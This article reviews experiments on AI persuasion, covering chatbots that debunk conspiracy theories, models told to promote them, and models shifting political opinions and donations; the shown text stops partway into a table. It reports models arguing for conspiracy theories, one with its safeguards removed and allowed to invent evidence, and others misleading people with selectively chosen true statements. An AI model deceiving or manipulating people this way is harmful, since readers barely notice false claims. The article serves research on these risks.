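A conversation with a chatbot might change someone's belief for reasons other than the evidence. The participant may trust a machine more than a person, enjoy the politeness, or give in after several long replies. *Just the Facts*, by the same three researchers as the 2024 study, describes two experiments that removed these possible causes one at a time. The first had eight groups and 1,290 participants in the paper's latest version (1,297 in an earlier one).

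| Group | What the researchers changed | People | Reduction in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dialogue | Nothing | 333 | Basis for comparison |
| Just-the-Facts | Told the model to inform, not persuade | 127 | Similar |
| No Facts | Told the model to persuade without evidence, counterargument or reasoning | 129 | Much smaller |
| Concise | Asked for short replies, about half the usual length | 137 | Similar |
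| Overt | Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | Similar |
| Adversarial | Presented the conversation as a debate | 131 | Similar |
| Abstracted Summary | Left the participant's own evidence out of the rated statement | 164 | Similar |
| Belief-First Rating | Took the first rating before participants set out their evidence | 137 | Similar |

Only the ban on evidence and reasoning made a large difference. The last two groups also help address the concern that the 2024 result came from how the researchers measured belief.

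The second experiment used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and added a control group that talked about something else. One group of 364 people received a single message written for them instead of a conversation, and this also reduced their belief in conspiracy theories. So back-and-forth discussion is not necessary, and the benefit seems to come from an answer that fits the person's own reasons.

The No Facts group also provides evidence against demand effects as the explanation. The model still told these participants that their theory was false, so they could guess the answer the researchers wanted as easily as anyone else. If people had lowered their ratings merely to be agreeable, belief should have fallen about as much in this group as in the others. The Overt group supports the same conclusion, because telling participants about the AI's aim did not increase the effect.

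"Similar" effects could still differ by a few points. The researchers chose group sizes that gave them an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the standard one. If the standard dialogue reduced belief by 13 points and the short replies by 10, an experiment of this size would probably miss the difference. The experiment shows that none of these features accounts for most of the effect, but several could each account for a little.

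Two further pieces of evidence are weaker. First, a language model classified the persuasive techniques in the conversations, and belief fell more where the AI relied on factual argument. But the techniques were not randomly assigned, so the AI may have used more facts with people who were already open to them. Second, Carnegie Mellon's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* reports that participants who felt persuaded "overwhelmingly cited" the AI's rational approach in explaining their reactions, though people may prefer to say that evidence changed their minds even if something else did.

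The identity of the messenger seems to matter less. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) describes a preregistered experiment with 955 participants, some of whom believed they were talking to a human expert. Belief fell in either case, and the change did not depend on whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a person, as Dolan (2025) reported in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*. A separate European team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), went further in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluding that chatbots succeed despite people seeing them as AI.

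But a model can become less persuasive when people distrust it. In the 2024 study, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, as did people who trusted institutions more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment on political and economic misconceptions. The group that received the heavier of two treatments designed to make the model seem biased rated it 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive. It seems that evidence produces most of the change when people are willing to listen, and that distrust can make them less willing.

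In these experiments, "facts" means the evidence and arguments in the model's messages. The researchers did not vary whether the claims were true, and someone reading several hundred words in a few minutes can check very little. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports that models instructed to argue for a conspiracy theory also increased belief, although arguing against one produced more large changes. So the mechanism that makes debunking work does not by itself protect people from false claims that sound like evidence.

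*Just the Facts* concludes that human debunkers might do as well if they could supply comparable evidence. The AI's advantage is having a relevant answer ready for almost any theory a participant names.

### Theories about recent events

If relevant evidence is what changes people's minds, debunking should be harder just after an event, when little evidence exists. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments. The first took place 3 to 11 days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024, and the second 6 to 8 days after the murder of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, in September 2025. Together they had 1,514 participants with conspiratorial views of the event. New Atlas reported that the paper has since appeared in *PNAS*.

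Half the participants talked with a version of Gemini, Google's model, for at least five rounds. A quarter read a list of 15 facts about the event with references to news organisations. The other quarter had the unrelated conversation about cats and dogs.

After the Trump shooting, the conversations reduced participants' belief in their own theories by 7.0 points more than in the cats-and-dogs group. After Kirk's murder, the difference was 7.5 points. The list of facts reduced belief by only about 1 point in each case. The conversations had a smaller effect than the 12 to 17 points in the 2024 study. A shortage of evidence may explain this, but the new samples also included people whose comments only hinted at a conspiracy and whose belief was lower to begin with.

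The model argued differently when less information was available. When the public knew almost nothing about the motives of the man who shot Trump, the share of the model's sentences that used facts and logic was 9.7 percentage points lower than in conversations about older theories. More of its sentences contained calls for caution while little was known, questions for the participant, or recommendations of reliable sources. After Kirk's murder, more information was available, and the model's methods were close to those it used for older theories, though it talked more about the harm that conspiracy theories do.

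These results qualify the claim that facts are what reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The two effects were about equally large even though the model had fewer facts in the first case. Pointing out that nobody yet has good evidence for a plot is also reasoning, which the No Facts instructions ruled out along with evidence. The researchers suggest another explanation, that people may not yet have held the new beliefs firmly and may have had little evidence of their own to defend.

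The conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories did not always increase trust in the official account. After the Trump shooting, they did not clearly raise that trust, perhaps because the authorities had hardly given an explanation. After Kirk's murder, they raised it by 5.1 points more than the unrelated conversation did, but not by significantly more than the list of facts did. Support for political violence did not change, but it was already low in every group.

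In 34 of the Kirk conversations, the model wrongly claimed that Kirk had not been murdered. Removing these conversations did not materially change the immediate effects, but they show that a model can be confidently wrong about recent events even when instructed to argue from evidence.

Dropout rates also differed between groups. In the Trump study, 32 people quit during the debunking conversation, 3 during the unrelated conversation and none while reading the facts. The researchers assumed that the beliefs of everyone who quit had not changed. They also calculated a worst case by removing the most extreme ratings from the groups that had lost fewer people, until all groups had lost the same share. In that case, the debunking conversation still had an advantage over the unrelated conversation, but its advantage over the list of facts became uncertain. In the Kirk study, where dropout rates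 were closer, both advantages remained.

### Whether doubt carries over to the next event

The follow-ups to both experiments asked about a new event, so they measured whether scepticism spread, not whether the first change lasted. The researchers compare this with prebunking, which prepares people to resist a false claim before they encounter it.

Separate evidence suggests that prebunking with AI-written text can work. WashU (2026), the news service of Washington University in St. Louis, described an experiment with 4,293 registered voters before the 2024 US election. Some first read a short AI-written article about a false election rumour, while others read a neutral article. Everyone then read a persuasive article supporting the rumour. Confidence in the rumour was 0.55 points lower on a ten-point scale among those who had read the AI-written article, though the effect was smaller a week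 later. The AI-written article was a fixed text about a rumour the researchers had chosen, so the experiment tested advance preparation rather than personalised argument.

Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a second gunman hid on his property and was later charged with attempted assassination. Starting four days after this incident, Costello, Rabb and colleagues surveyed 270 people from the earlier experiment who had believed a conspiracy theory about the first attempt. Compared with the two control groups combined, participants who had talked with the debunking model had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second attempt would remain hidden from most people. The result held when the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up survey.

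The Kirk follow-up was larger and less encouraging. Two and a half weeks after Kirk's murder, an attacker shot people and started a fire at a church in Michigan. Among 872 returning participants, those who had talked with the debunking model were only 0.5 points less inclined to believe a conspiracy was behind the attack (interval from 3.3 points less to 2.4 points more). They scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, such as the belief that hidden groups control world events. When the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned, this difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant.

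The researchers then ran a more sensitive analysis, also preregistered. They tested whether the people who had changed their minds most about Kirk's murder were also less conspiratorial a month later, rather than comparing groups. About 12% of a person's change was still visible in their beliefs about the church attack, and 19% in their general conspiracy beliefs. This analysis does not rely on random assignment, so something other than the conversation could have made the same people both easier to persuade and more sceptical later, and the researchers call the result merely suggestive.

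## Experiments that increased belief in conspiracy theories

In nearly all the debunking experiments, the model argued for the true side, so those experiments can't show whether it succeeded because it was right or because it was good at arguing. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues separated the two by instructing models to argue for conspiracy theories, which they call "bunking", as well as against them. The latest version of their paper reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans.

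### Undecided people moved both ways

The 2024 *Science* study recruited believers, who have little room to believe more. This time the researchers wanted people whose belief could rise or fall, so they asked participants to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A language model screened out descriptions that expressed firm belief or firm rejection. Participants then rated the theory from 0 to 100, and only those who gave ratings between 25 and 75 continued. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk with a model that argued either for or against their theory. Each participant could send up to ten messages.

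The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Its instructions allowed it to lie and invent evidence, whichever side it argued. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, and the two effects were also large and about equal. OpenAI's default safety training did not stop the model from promoting conspiracy theories when told to.

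The first three experiments had no control group that talked about something else, which makes it harder to tell whether the model raised and lowered belief equally well. If undecided people's ratings would have risen by 2 points merely because the researchers asked twice, the model's own effect would be a rise of 11.6 points in one group and a fall of 14.1 in the other, so debunking would have had the larger effect. Such a drift is probably small, since the researchers did not select people with extreme ratings, and a drift shared by both groups can't affect the 25.7-point gap between them. The side the model took clearly made a large difference, but it is less certain that debunking was no more effective than promoting the conspiracy theories.

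The averages also don't show that large shifts were more common in debunking. For example, ten people shift by an average of 12 points if each of them moves by 12, but also if eight move by 5 and two move by 40. Someone who drops from 50 to 10 has more or less settled the question, whereas someone who rises from 50 to 62 is still undecided.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that the truth may have an advantage in producing lasting or consequential changes, though they say this needs further research. Perhaps a true account can sometimes offer a fact that settles the matter, but a model free to invent evidence could have invented such a fact too. The experiments did not test why that model moved fewer people that far.

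### When the truth has an advantage

Separate experiments suggest that choosing undecided participants matters. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave undergraduates 30 hard questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. The students then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most groups, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong.

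In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student had been very unsure about, and the model always argued for the answer the student had not chosen. In the first experiment, it persuaded students 82% of the time when its answer was false and 76% of the time when its answer was true, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second experiment also found no persuasive advantage for true answers on this question.

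The first question was different because students had answered it very confidently. Across the two experiments, the model persuaded 84% of the students it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. Presumably, confident students who were right knew something that helped them resist a bad argument, while those who were wrong knew less that would help them resist a good one.

This helps to explain the result for conspiracy theories. Jones and colleagues found no truth advantage among people who rated a theory between 25 and 75, and these people may know little about it. An engineer who knows a program well should be harder to mislead about it than about an unfamiliar one.

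Knowledge only partly protected students, however. In the third experiment, with 420 students, the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model always argued for the wrong answer. It persuaded 42% of the students who talked with it. Others saw only a one-line message stating that the wrong answer was correct, and 17% of them switched. Some students evidently deferred to the AI without being given a reason, but more switched when it argued for the wrong answer.

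### What participants noticed

Participants did not rate the bunking model as more biased than the debunking one, and they rated it higher for the quality of its arguments, telling them something new and being collaborative. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after bunking. A company that trained a chatbot on ratings like these would reward the version that misled people.

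A chatbot's conversational style may contribute to this. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which the more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was badly wrong. Tools for checking the answers made users more sceptical. People also tend to miss inaccurate claims in conversations about politics.

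In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, nobody told the students whether their answers were right, but they were still more suspicious of an adviser that had argued for wrong answers. Afterwards they rated how often the adviser had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. An adviser that had always argued for the right answer on the first four questions scored 3.0, and one that had always argued for the wrong answer scored 4.0. This suspicion did not make the students more careful. On the last question, the consistently wrong adviser persuaded 89% of its students and the consistently right one persuaded 90%.

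When students did learn the correct answer after each conversation, the wrong adviser's success rate fell to 61%, compared with 95% for the right one. Even then, they thought it about equally likely that the wrong adviser had made honest mistakes and that someone had instructed it to mislead them, although the second was true. The difference matters because a person can guard against a careless adviser by double-checking its answers on hard questions, but a deceptive one may be accurate until an important question comes up.

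### An instruction to use only true claims

In the third experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues went back to the standard GPT-4o and told it to persuade without lying or inventing evidence. Arguing for a theory now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered it by 11.0.

An earlier version of the paper, which reported the first three experiments, also includes accuracy scores. One language model picked out the factual claims in each conversation, and another, connected to a search engine, scored each claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true).

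| Experiment | Model | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | Accuracy when arguing for | Accuracy when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 70 | 79 |
| Second | Standard GPT-4o | Similar to the fall | Similar to the rise | 77 | 89 |
| Third | Standard GPT-4o, only true claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 90 | 91 |

The instruction made the two sides almost equally accurate. The same model could avoid many of its earlier false claims when told to, so those claims did not come from a lack of knowledge. The debunking model had also made false claims, and it was no less effective without them. An automated checker may favour official accounts over the theories that dispute them, so the scores are only a rough guide to the truth.

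The 4.6-point increase averages two opposite effects. In about 15% of the bunking conversations in the third experiment, the model did not really argue for the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. The researchers read 60 of these conversations and found that the model often began by supporting the theory, then turned against it as it set out accurate facts. The other 85% of conversations must therefore have raised belief by about 8 points on average.

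A truthful case for a conspiracy theory was therefore less persuasive than a dishonest one, but it still increased belief. When the researchers compared only theories for which the model would argue either side, debunking's effect was 3.2 points larger (interval 0.2 to 6.1). Truth thus has a fairly small advantage when both sides have to be accurate.

Belief rose even in the quarter of bunking conversations with the highest accuracy scores, by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three experiments. The researchers' explanation is paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, a model arguing that the US government staged the attacks of 11 September 2001 could correctly report that American military leaders proposed staging attacks in 1962 to justify invading Cuba. If it leaves out that President Kennedy rejected the plan, a reader may draw the wrong conclusion.

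Checking every claim in such a conversation might therefore turn up nothing to correct, because the fault lies in what the model selected and omitted. Whoever controls the model also has to add the instruction, and someone who wants to spread a false theory will not add it.

### Refusals and social media posts

Developers can sell a model that debunks conspiracy theories and hardly ever promotes them, which GPT-4o's default training did not achieve. In the latest version of the paper, which covers several newer models, GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories, and it argued effectively against them in *Just the Facts*. Refusals protect people only while the safeguards are in place, though, and the first experiment shows how a model behaves without them.

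The researchers also asked participants to write mock social media posts, to see what they might pass on. Debunking greatly improved the posts, while bunking had little effect on them. People may be reluctant to risk their reputation on a theory they only half believe. If real posts follow the same pattern, a misleading chatbot would spread false theories more slowly than the changes in belief suggest. But people also act on beliefs they never post about; for example, a parent who comes to distrust a vaccine may skip the appointment.

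In each of the first three experiments, debunking worked less well, relative to bunking, on people who generally tended to believe in conspiracy theories. Trust in AI made no consistent difference, unlike in the 2024 study, where people who trusted AI more changed their minds more.

### Correction by a second conversation

Everyone who talked with the bunking model received a correction immediately afterwards. They first read that the AI might have given them false information and answered questions to confirm they understood. Then they talked with a second AI, which had the whole first conversation and the first model's instructions. Its task was to identify and rebut each specific false claim.

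Belief fell by 19.2 points, more than the 13.6 points it had risen in the first experiment, leaving people about 5.6 points more sceptical than when they began. People who had talked only with the debunking model ended 12.1 points more sceptical, so the correction may have reversed the earlier rise without having the full effect of debunking.

The conditions of this test favored correction. The second AI had the first AI's exact claims and answered them within minutes, whereas someone misled by a chatbot at home may never hear a rebuttal, or may hear a general one that doesn't address the claims that convinced them. The demand effect is also a serious concern, because participants had just confirmed in writing that some of the first AI's statements were false.

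The result fits the idea of corruption, because people gave up the new belief after they learned how the AI had misled them. However, they received new counterarguments at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the effect of learning about the deception from the effect of the counterarguments.

The experiment also did not measure whether the new belief would have lasted. It tested whether a correction could reverse the belief immediately, and because every misled participant received the correction, researchers had no group in which to measure the uncorrected belief a month later. Ethics rules make such a group hard to justify. Researchers who deceive participants generally have to reveal the deception as soon as they reasonably can, and a false belief about vaccines or elections could harm people in the meantime. The two-month follow-up in the 2024 study raised no such problem because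 its participants had heard arguments against false theories.

The closest evidence on whether falsehoods last is about memory. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) describes an experiment on witness interviews in which a generative chatbot induced 36.4% of the possible false memories. A week later the figure was 36.8%, and the paper concludes that the number remained constant.

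The effect did shrink relative to the control group, whose false memories rose from 10.8% to 20.4% over the same week. The difference between the groups fell from 25.6 to 16.4 points, so 64% of the effect remained. Belief in a conspiracy theory could fade faster than a false memory, because friends and news reports may contradict it, whereas few people will contradict a detail that someone remembers from an event. The belief could also last longer if the believer looks for more evidence.

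Researchers could get closer to an answer by using a theory about something harmless, telling people beforehand that the AI may deceive them, and waiting a week before correcting it. The warning might make people more suspicious than they would be at home, so the immediate effect would probably be smaller. But the study would show how much of that effect remained after a week without correction.

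## Experiments on political attitudes

People can reasonably disagree about a smoking ban, so researchers who change someone's opinion about it have less reason to undo the change before a follow-up than researchers who promote a conspiracy theory. Political experiments therefore provide the best evidence on how long an AI's influence lasts when the AI is not simply arguing for the truth.

### The 2025 study and its follow-up after one month

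In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 19 models argued for positions on 707 British political issues. The models ranged from one small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, two of the most capable systems in May 2025. The researchers balanced left-leaning and right-leaning positions, because a model that argued only for popular left-wing policies might have succeeded for reasons unrelated to its arguments.

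Averaged over all the models and methods, a conversation raised agreement with the model's position by 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. A message written by GPT-4o raised agreement by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model raised it by 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message raised agreement by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 points more. A seven-turn conversation contains far more text than a 200-word message, so the comparison doesn't show that the back-and-forth itself caused the larger effect. In *Just the Facts*, a single message reduced belief in conspiracy theories when it answered a person's own reasons for believing them.

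One month later, the researchers recontacted people from the first of their three experiments, which contained two conversations. For the conversation that covered ten issues, 36% of the immediate effect remained, or a little over 3 of about 9 points. For the one that drew on a much longer list, 42% remained.

This estimate from Hackenburg and colleagues covers only people who had talked with GPT-4o. Other systems in the study were more persuasive and made more false claims, and the follow-up doesn't show whether the effects of those systems faded at the same rate.

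### What raised persuasiveness

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. On average, persuasiveness rose by 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used in initial training. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable product, could matter more. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, but the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. Based on the trend for size, a model would need more than 100 times the computing power to gain that much.

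Hackenburg and colleagues also post-trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person's attitude would change. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of openly available models by 2.3 points, from 7.3. A small version of Meta's Llama model went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So someone with modest resources and enough data on past conversations could build a strong persuader without a large AI company's help.

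The same method added only 0.6 points to the commercial models, which already averaged 9.8. Their candidate replies may have been so similar that it hardly mattered which one the researchers chose. Training models to imitate the most persuasive conversations made no significant difference.

Personalisation had a small effect too. Giving the model information about a participant, such as their first rating, reasons, age or party, added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1 point. A profile supplied in advance may add little because the model reads people's objections as they type them. This could reconcile the result with the debunking experiments, where the benefit seemed to come from answering each person's own reasons.

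The researchers also gave the models eight different instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible had an effect of 8.3 points, while those told to present plenty of facts and evidence had the largest effect, 10.6 points. Two well-known techniques, deep canvassing and moral reframing, did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. In deep canvassing, the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing. Moral reframing presents a policy as serving moral values the listener already holds.

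Moral reframing was also weak in *Dialogues on Democracy*, where appeals to Republicans' values had no significant effect beyond that of the information. Neither experiment tried to change anyone's values. They suggest that current models change political opinions mostly by giving people information, as in the earlier example of the man who comes to support a prison because of figures on burglary.

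### Claim density and its cost in accuracy

Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. For example, "Forty councils have banned smoking in their parks" counts as one claim because someone could look it up, but "Children deserve clean air" counts as none.

Much as in the conspiracy experiments, one model identified 466,769 claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and another scored their accuracy from 0 to 100. To check the method, two professional fact-checkers reviewed 198 of the messages. Their claim counts correlated with the models' at 0.87, and their accuracy scores at 0.84.

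Instructions that led the models to make more claims produced larger effects. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38). Random assignment of the instructions made the groups comparable. But an instruction to tell stories changes more than the number of claims, so some of the difference may come from the stories.

Most of the claims were accurate. The average score was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

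| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 | Share of accurate claims fell by 12.5 percentage points |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect (open models) | +2.3 | Share fell by 2.2 percentage points |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | Share fell from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o |
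| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | Share rose by 4.9 percentage points |

The instruction that produced the 62% figure was to provide high-quality facts. It led the newer GPT-4o to make more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions, and many of the extra claims were wrong.

The researchers tested whether false claims made people change their minds by telling a large version of Llama to use fabricated information. This did not make the model significantly more persuasive (the estimated change was −0.7 points). The test was weak, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, which provide better evidence, the researchers found no sign that more inaccurate claims went with more persuasion after accounting for the total number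 of claims. False claims therefore seem to be a by-product of making many claims, rather than the reason the models persuaded people.

The distinction hardly matters to a listener. The researchers used a statistical model to identify the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, based on the AI model, the instruction and the training. These conversations raised agreement by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed. They contained 22.5 claims each, of which 30% (about seven) were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% (about one) in the average conversation.

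### Voters in three countries

People may easily change their rating of a park smoking ban because few have thought hard about it, but voters usually know whom they prefer in a presidential election. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could change voters' preferences before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned each participant to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs.

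*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* found that preferences moved significantly towards the candidate the model supported. Its abstract describes the effects as larger than those researchers typically observe from video advertisements. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that people in all three countries moved towards the candidate they had liked less.

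According to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, the conversations lasted only three to five rounds, and roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. This is close to the 36% and 42% for policy opinions in Britain, though the countries and questions differed. The two studies are not fully independent, because Hause Lin and David Rand worked on both.

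Facts and evidence about policy persuaded voters more than arguments about the candidates' personalities, but the facts were not always accurate. In all three countries, models arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, as Nature Asia (2025) reported. In a commentary, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai argue that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in models' knowledge even when the models are instructed to be truthful. Even with such instructions, one side's voters may therefore hear more falsehoods than the other's.

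Nature Asia also points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would appear in a real campaign. A campaign would have to get voters to start such a conversation and stay in it. The outcomes were people's stated preferences and intentions, which may differ from how they voted.

### AI against laypeople, debaters and canvassers

These results don't show whether a person could have done as well. Until recently, people and models seemed about equally persuasive. Hölbling and colleagues pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants, and found almost no difference (g = 0.02). But results varied widely between studies, and seven of the 12 comparisons used a single piece of text rather than a conversation. GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 wrote five of those texts.

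Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much harder test in 2026, using newer models and human persuaders selected for skill. Across four preregistered experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated one of ten positions on British policy and then exchanged written messages with either an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, without being told which it was. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a nonpolitical topic. The AI persuaders included several versions of Claude and ChatGPT, as well as Grok and Gemini. All were instructed to provide information, the instruction that had worked best in 2025.

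| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations, as part of the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | The list of issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
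| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's effect was about 13 points, larger than that of every human group, including people with strong reasons to try hard. The tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 ordinary people who competed over four rounds. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinal of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policy positions to argue for, earned more the closer they came to the AI's effect, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, earned £140 an hour, and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

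Averages could hide a few very persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. The highest of these 318 estimates, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, 4.0 points below the AI's. The method pulls extreme estimates towards the group's average, because a persuader with a dozen conversations can score high by luck. Without this adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the AI's, but chance alone would produce about 16.

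Coaching did not help much either. The coaching tool let debaters talk with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's views, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their effect rose by 1.0 point, but the interval ran from −0.5 to 2.5, so the gain may have been due to chance.

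When the researchers compared the debaters only with the AI's results in the same experiment, the AI led by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points afterwards. The 6.0-point lead is the right baseline for judging this gain, rather than the 4.6-point lead over uncoached debaters in the table. Part of the narrowing from 6.0 to 4.1 points comes from the statistical comparison rather than from any clear improvement in the debaters.

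The fourth experiment measured donations rather than opinions. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers whose firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI increased both the number of donors and the average amount they gave.

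Participants had only just received the £1 bonus, so an AI might not triple large or regular donations. The setting may also have put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. They typed to strangers, could not begin a message while waiting for a reply, and could not paste prepared text. The researchers disabled pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations. People who normally persuade face to face, or who already have their listener's trust, might do better.

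### Why the AI persuaded more

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, which gave it room for about 37 factual claims in a conversation. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more claims, an increase of 1.6, which implies they had made only about three before.

If the amount of information explains the AI's lead, an AI that writes like a human should lose it. The researchers therefore added a version of the AI that had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep its messages as short as a debater's. Models don't follow instructions about length exactly, so the researchers reset the requested length every day with this formula:

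target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the AI's average so far, and p is the share of the data already collected. If E is 51 words and the AI has averaged 61 words over the first 40% of the experiment, the new target is (51 − 0.4 × 61) ÷ 0.6, or about 44 words, which would bring the final average back to 51. In practice the AI averaged 55 words, close to the debaters' 54.

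The AI that gave slower, shorter replies made about 12 claims per conversation, and its effect was 4.2 points smaller than that of the unrestricted AI. Its effect was the same as that of the coached debaters (difference 0.0, interval −1.7 to 1.6). Its conversations ran for as many turns as the unrestricted AI's, so people leaving sooner does not explain its smaller effect.

Participants' ratings changed as the explanation predicts. Ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by about half as much, and the AI seemed more human than before.

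The researchers then compared all 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' average effects. This group-level result doesn't mean that the number of claims in one conversation would predict how much one person's attitude changes. At equal numbers of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and the unrestricted AI (interval −3.0 to 1.1).

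Each additional claim seems to have less effect as the number of claims grows. Going from 12 to 37 claims added 4.2 points, or about 0.17 points per claim. The 2025 study had found 0.3 points per claim, in conversations that usually contained fewer claims. The 2026 analysis accounts for this by using the logarithm of the number of claims, which treats a rise from 5 to 10 like a rise from 20 to 40.

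However, the number of claims doesn't explain why the coached debaters tied with the restricted AI. After coaching, the debaters made between four and five claims per conversation, while the restricted AI made 12. If only the number mattered, the AI should have won by three or four points, judging by how much it lost when its claims fell from 37 to 12. Each of the debaters' claims was apparently more persuasive on average. When the researchers included the restricted AI and compared humans with AI at equal numbers of claims, humans were 1.4 points ahead, although the interval (−0.1 to 3.0) just included zero.

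Shortening and slowing the AI's replies also changed several things at once. Shorter messages contain fewer words as well as fewer claims, and a reply that arrives after a minute and a half gives the reader time to think of objections. In an analysis that included both, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words, but the researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own.

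Even if claims are the cause, they could work in several ways. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People might also treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the items on it. If so, a long list of poor arguments would work nearly as well as a long list of good ones.

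### False claims and prior knowledge

Participants could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information. After each conversation, they rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and this rating had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. People who heard more accurate claims felt they had learned more, and so did people who heard more inaccurate ones. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

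The researchers did not ask participants to pick out false claims or give them time to look anything up, so people might do better if they were trying to check. But people chatting about housing policy at home are not usually trying to check either. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, and participants would hardly have noticed which kind they had.

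This result can hold even though, in the experiments on conspiracy theories, an instruction to use only true claims made the model much less effective at promoting a theory. There are plenty of facts for and against a change in housing policy, so a persuader can replace a false claim with a true one without becoming much less persuasive. Someone arguing that the government staged a terrorist attack has far fewer facts to use.

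Knowledge of an issue made a modest difference. Among people who knew less about their issue before the conversation, the AI was 7.0 points more persuasive than the human persuaders, and among people who knew more, it was 5.4 points more persuasive. It is tempting to conclude that informed people resist AI better, but these figures measure the gap between AI and human persuaders, and the gap can shrink for different reasons. Consider some invented figures:

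| | Effect of AI | Effect of humans | AI's lead |
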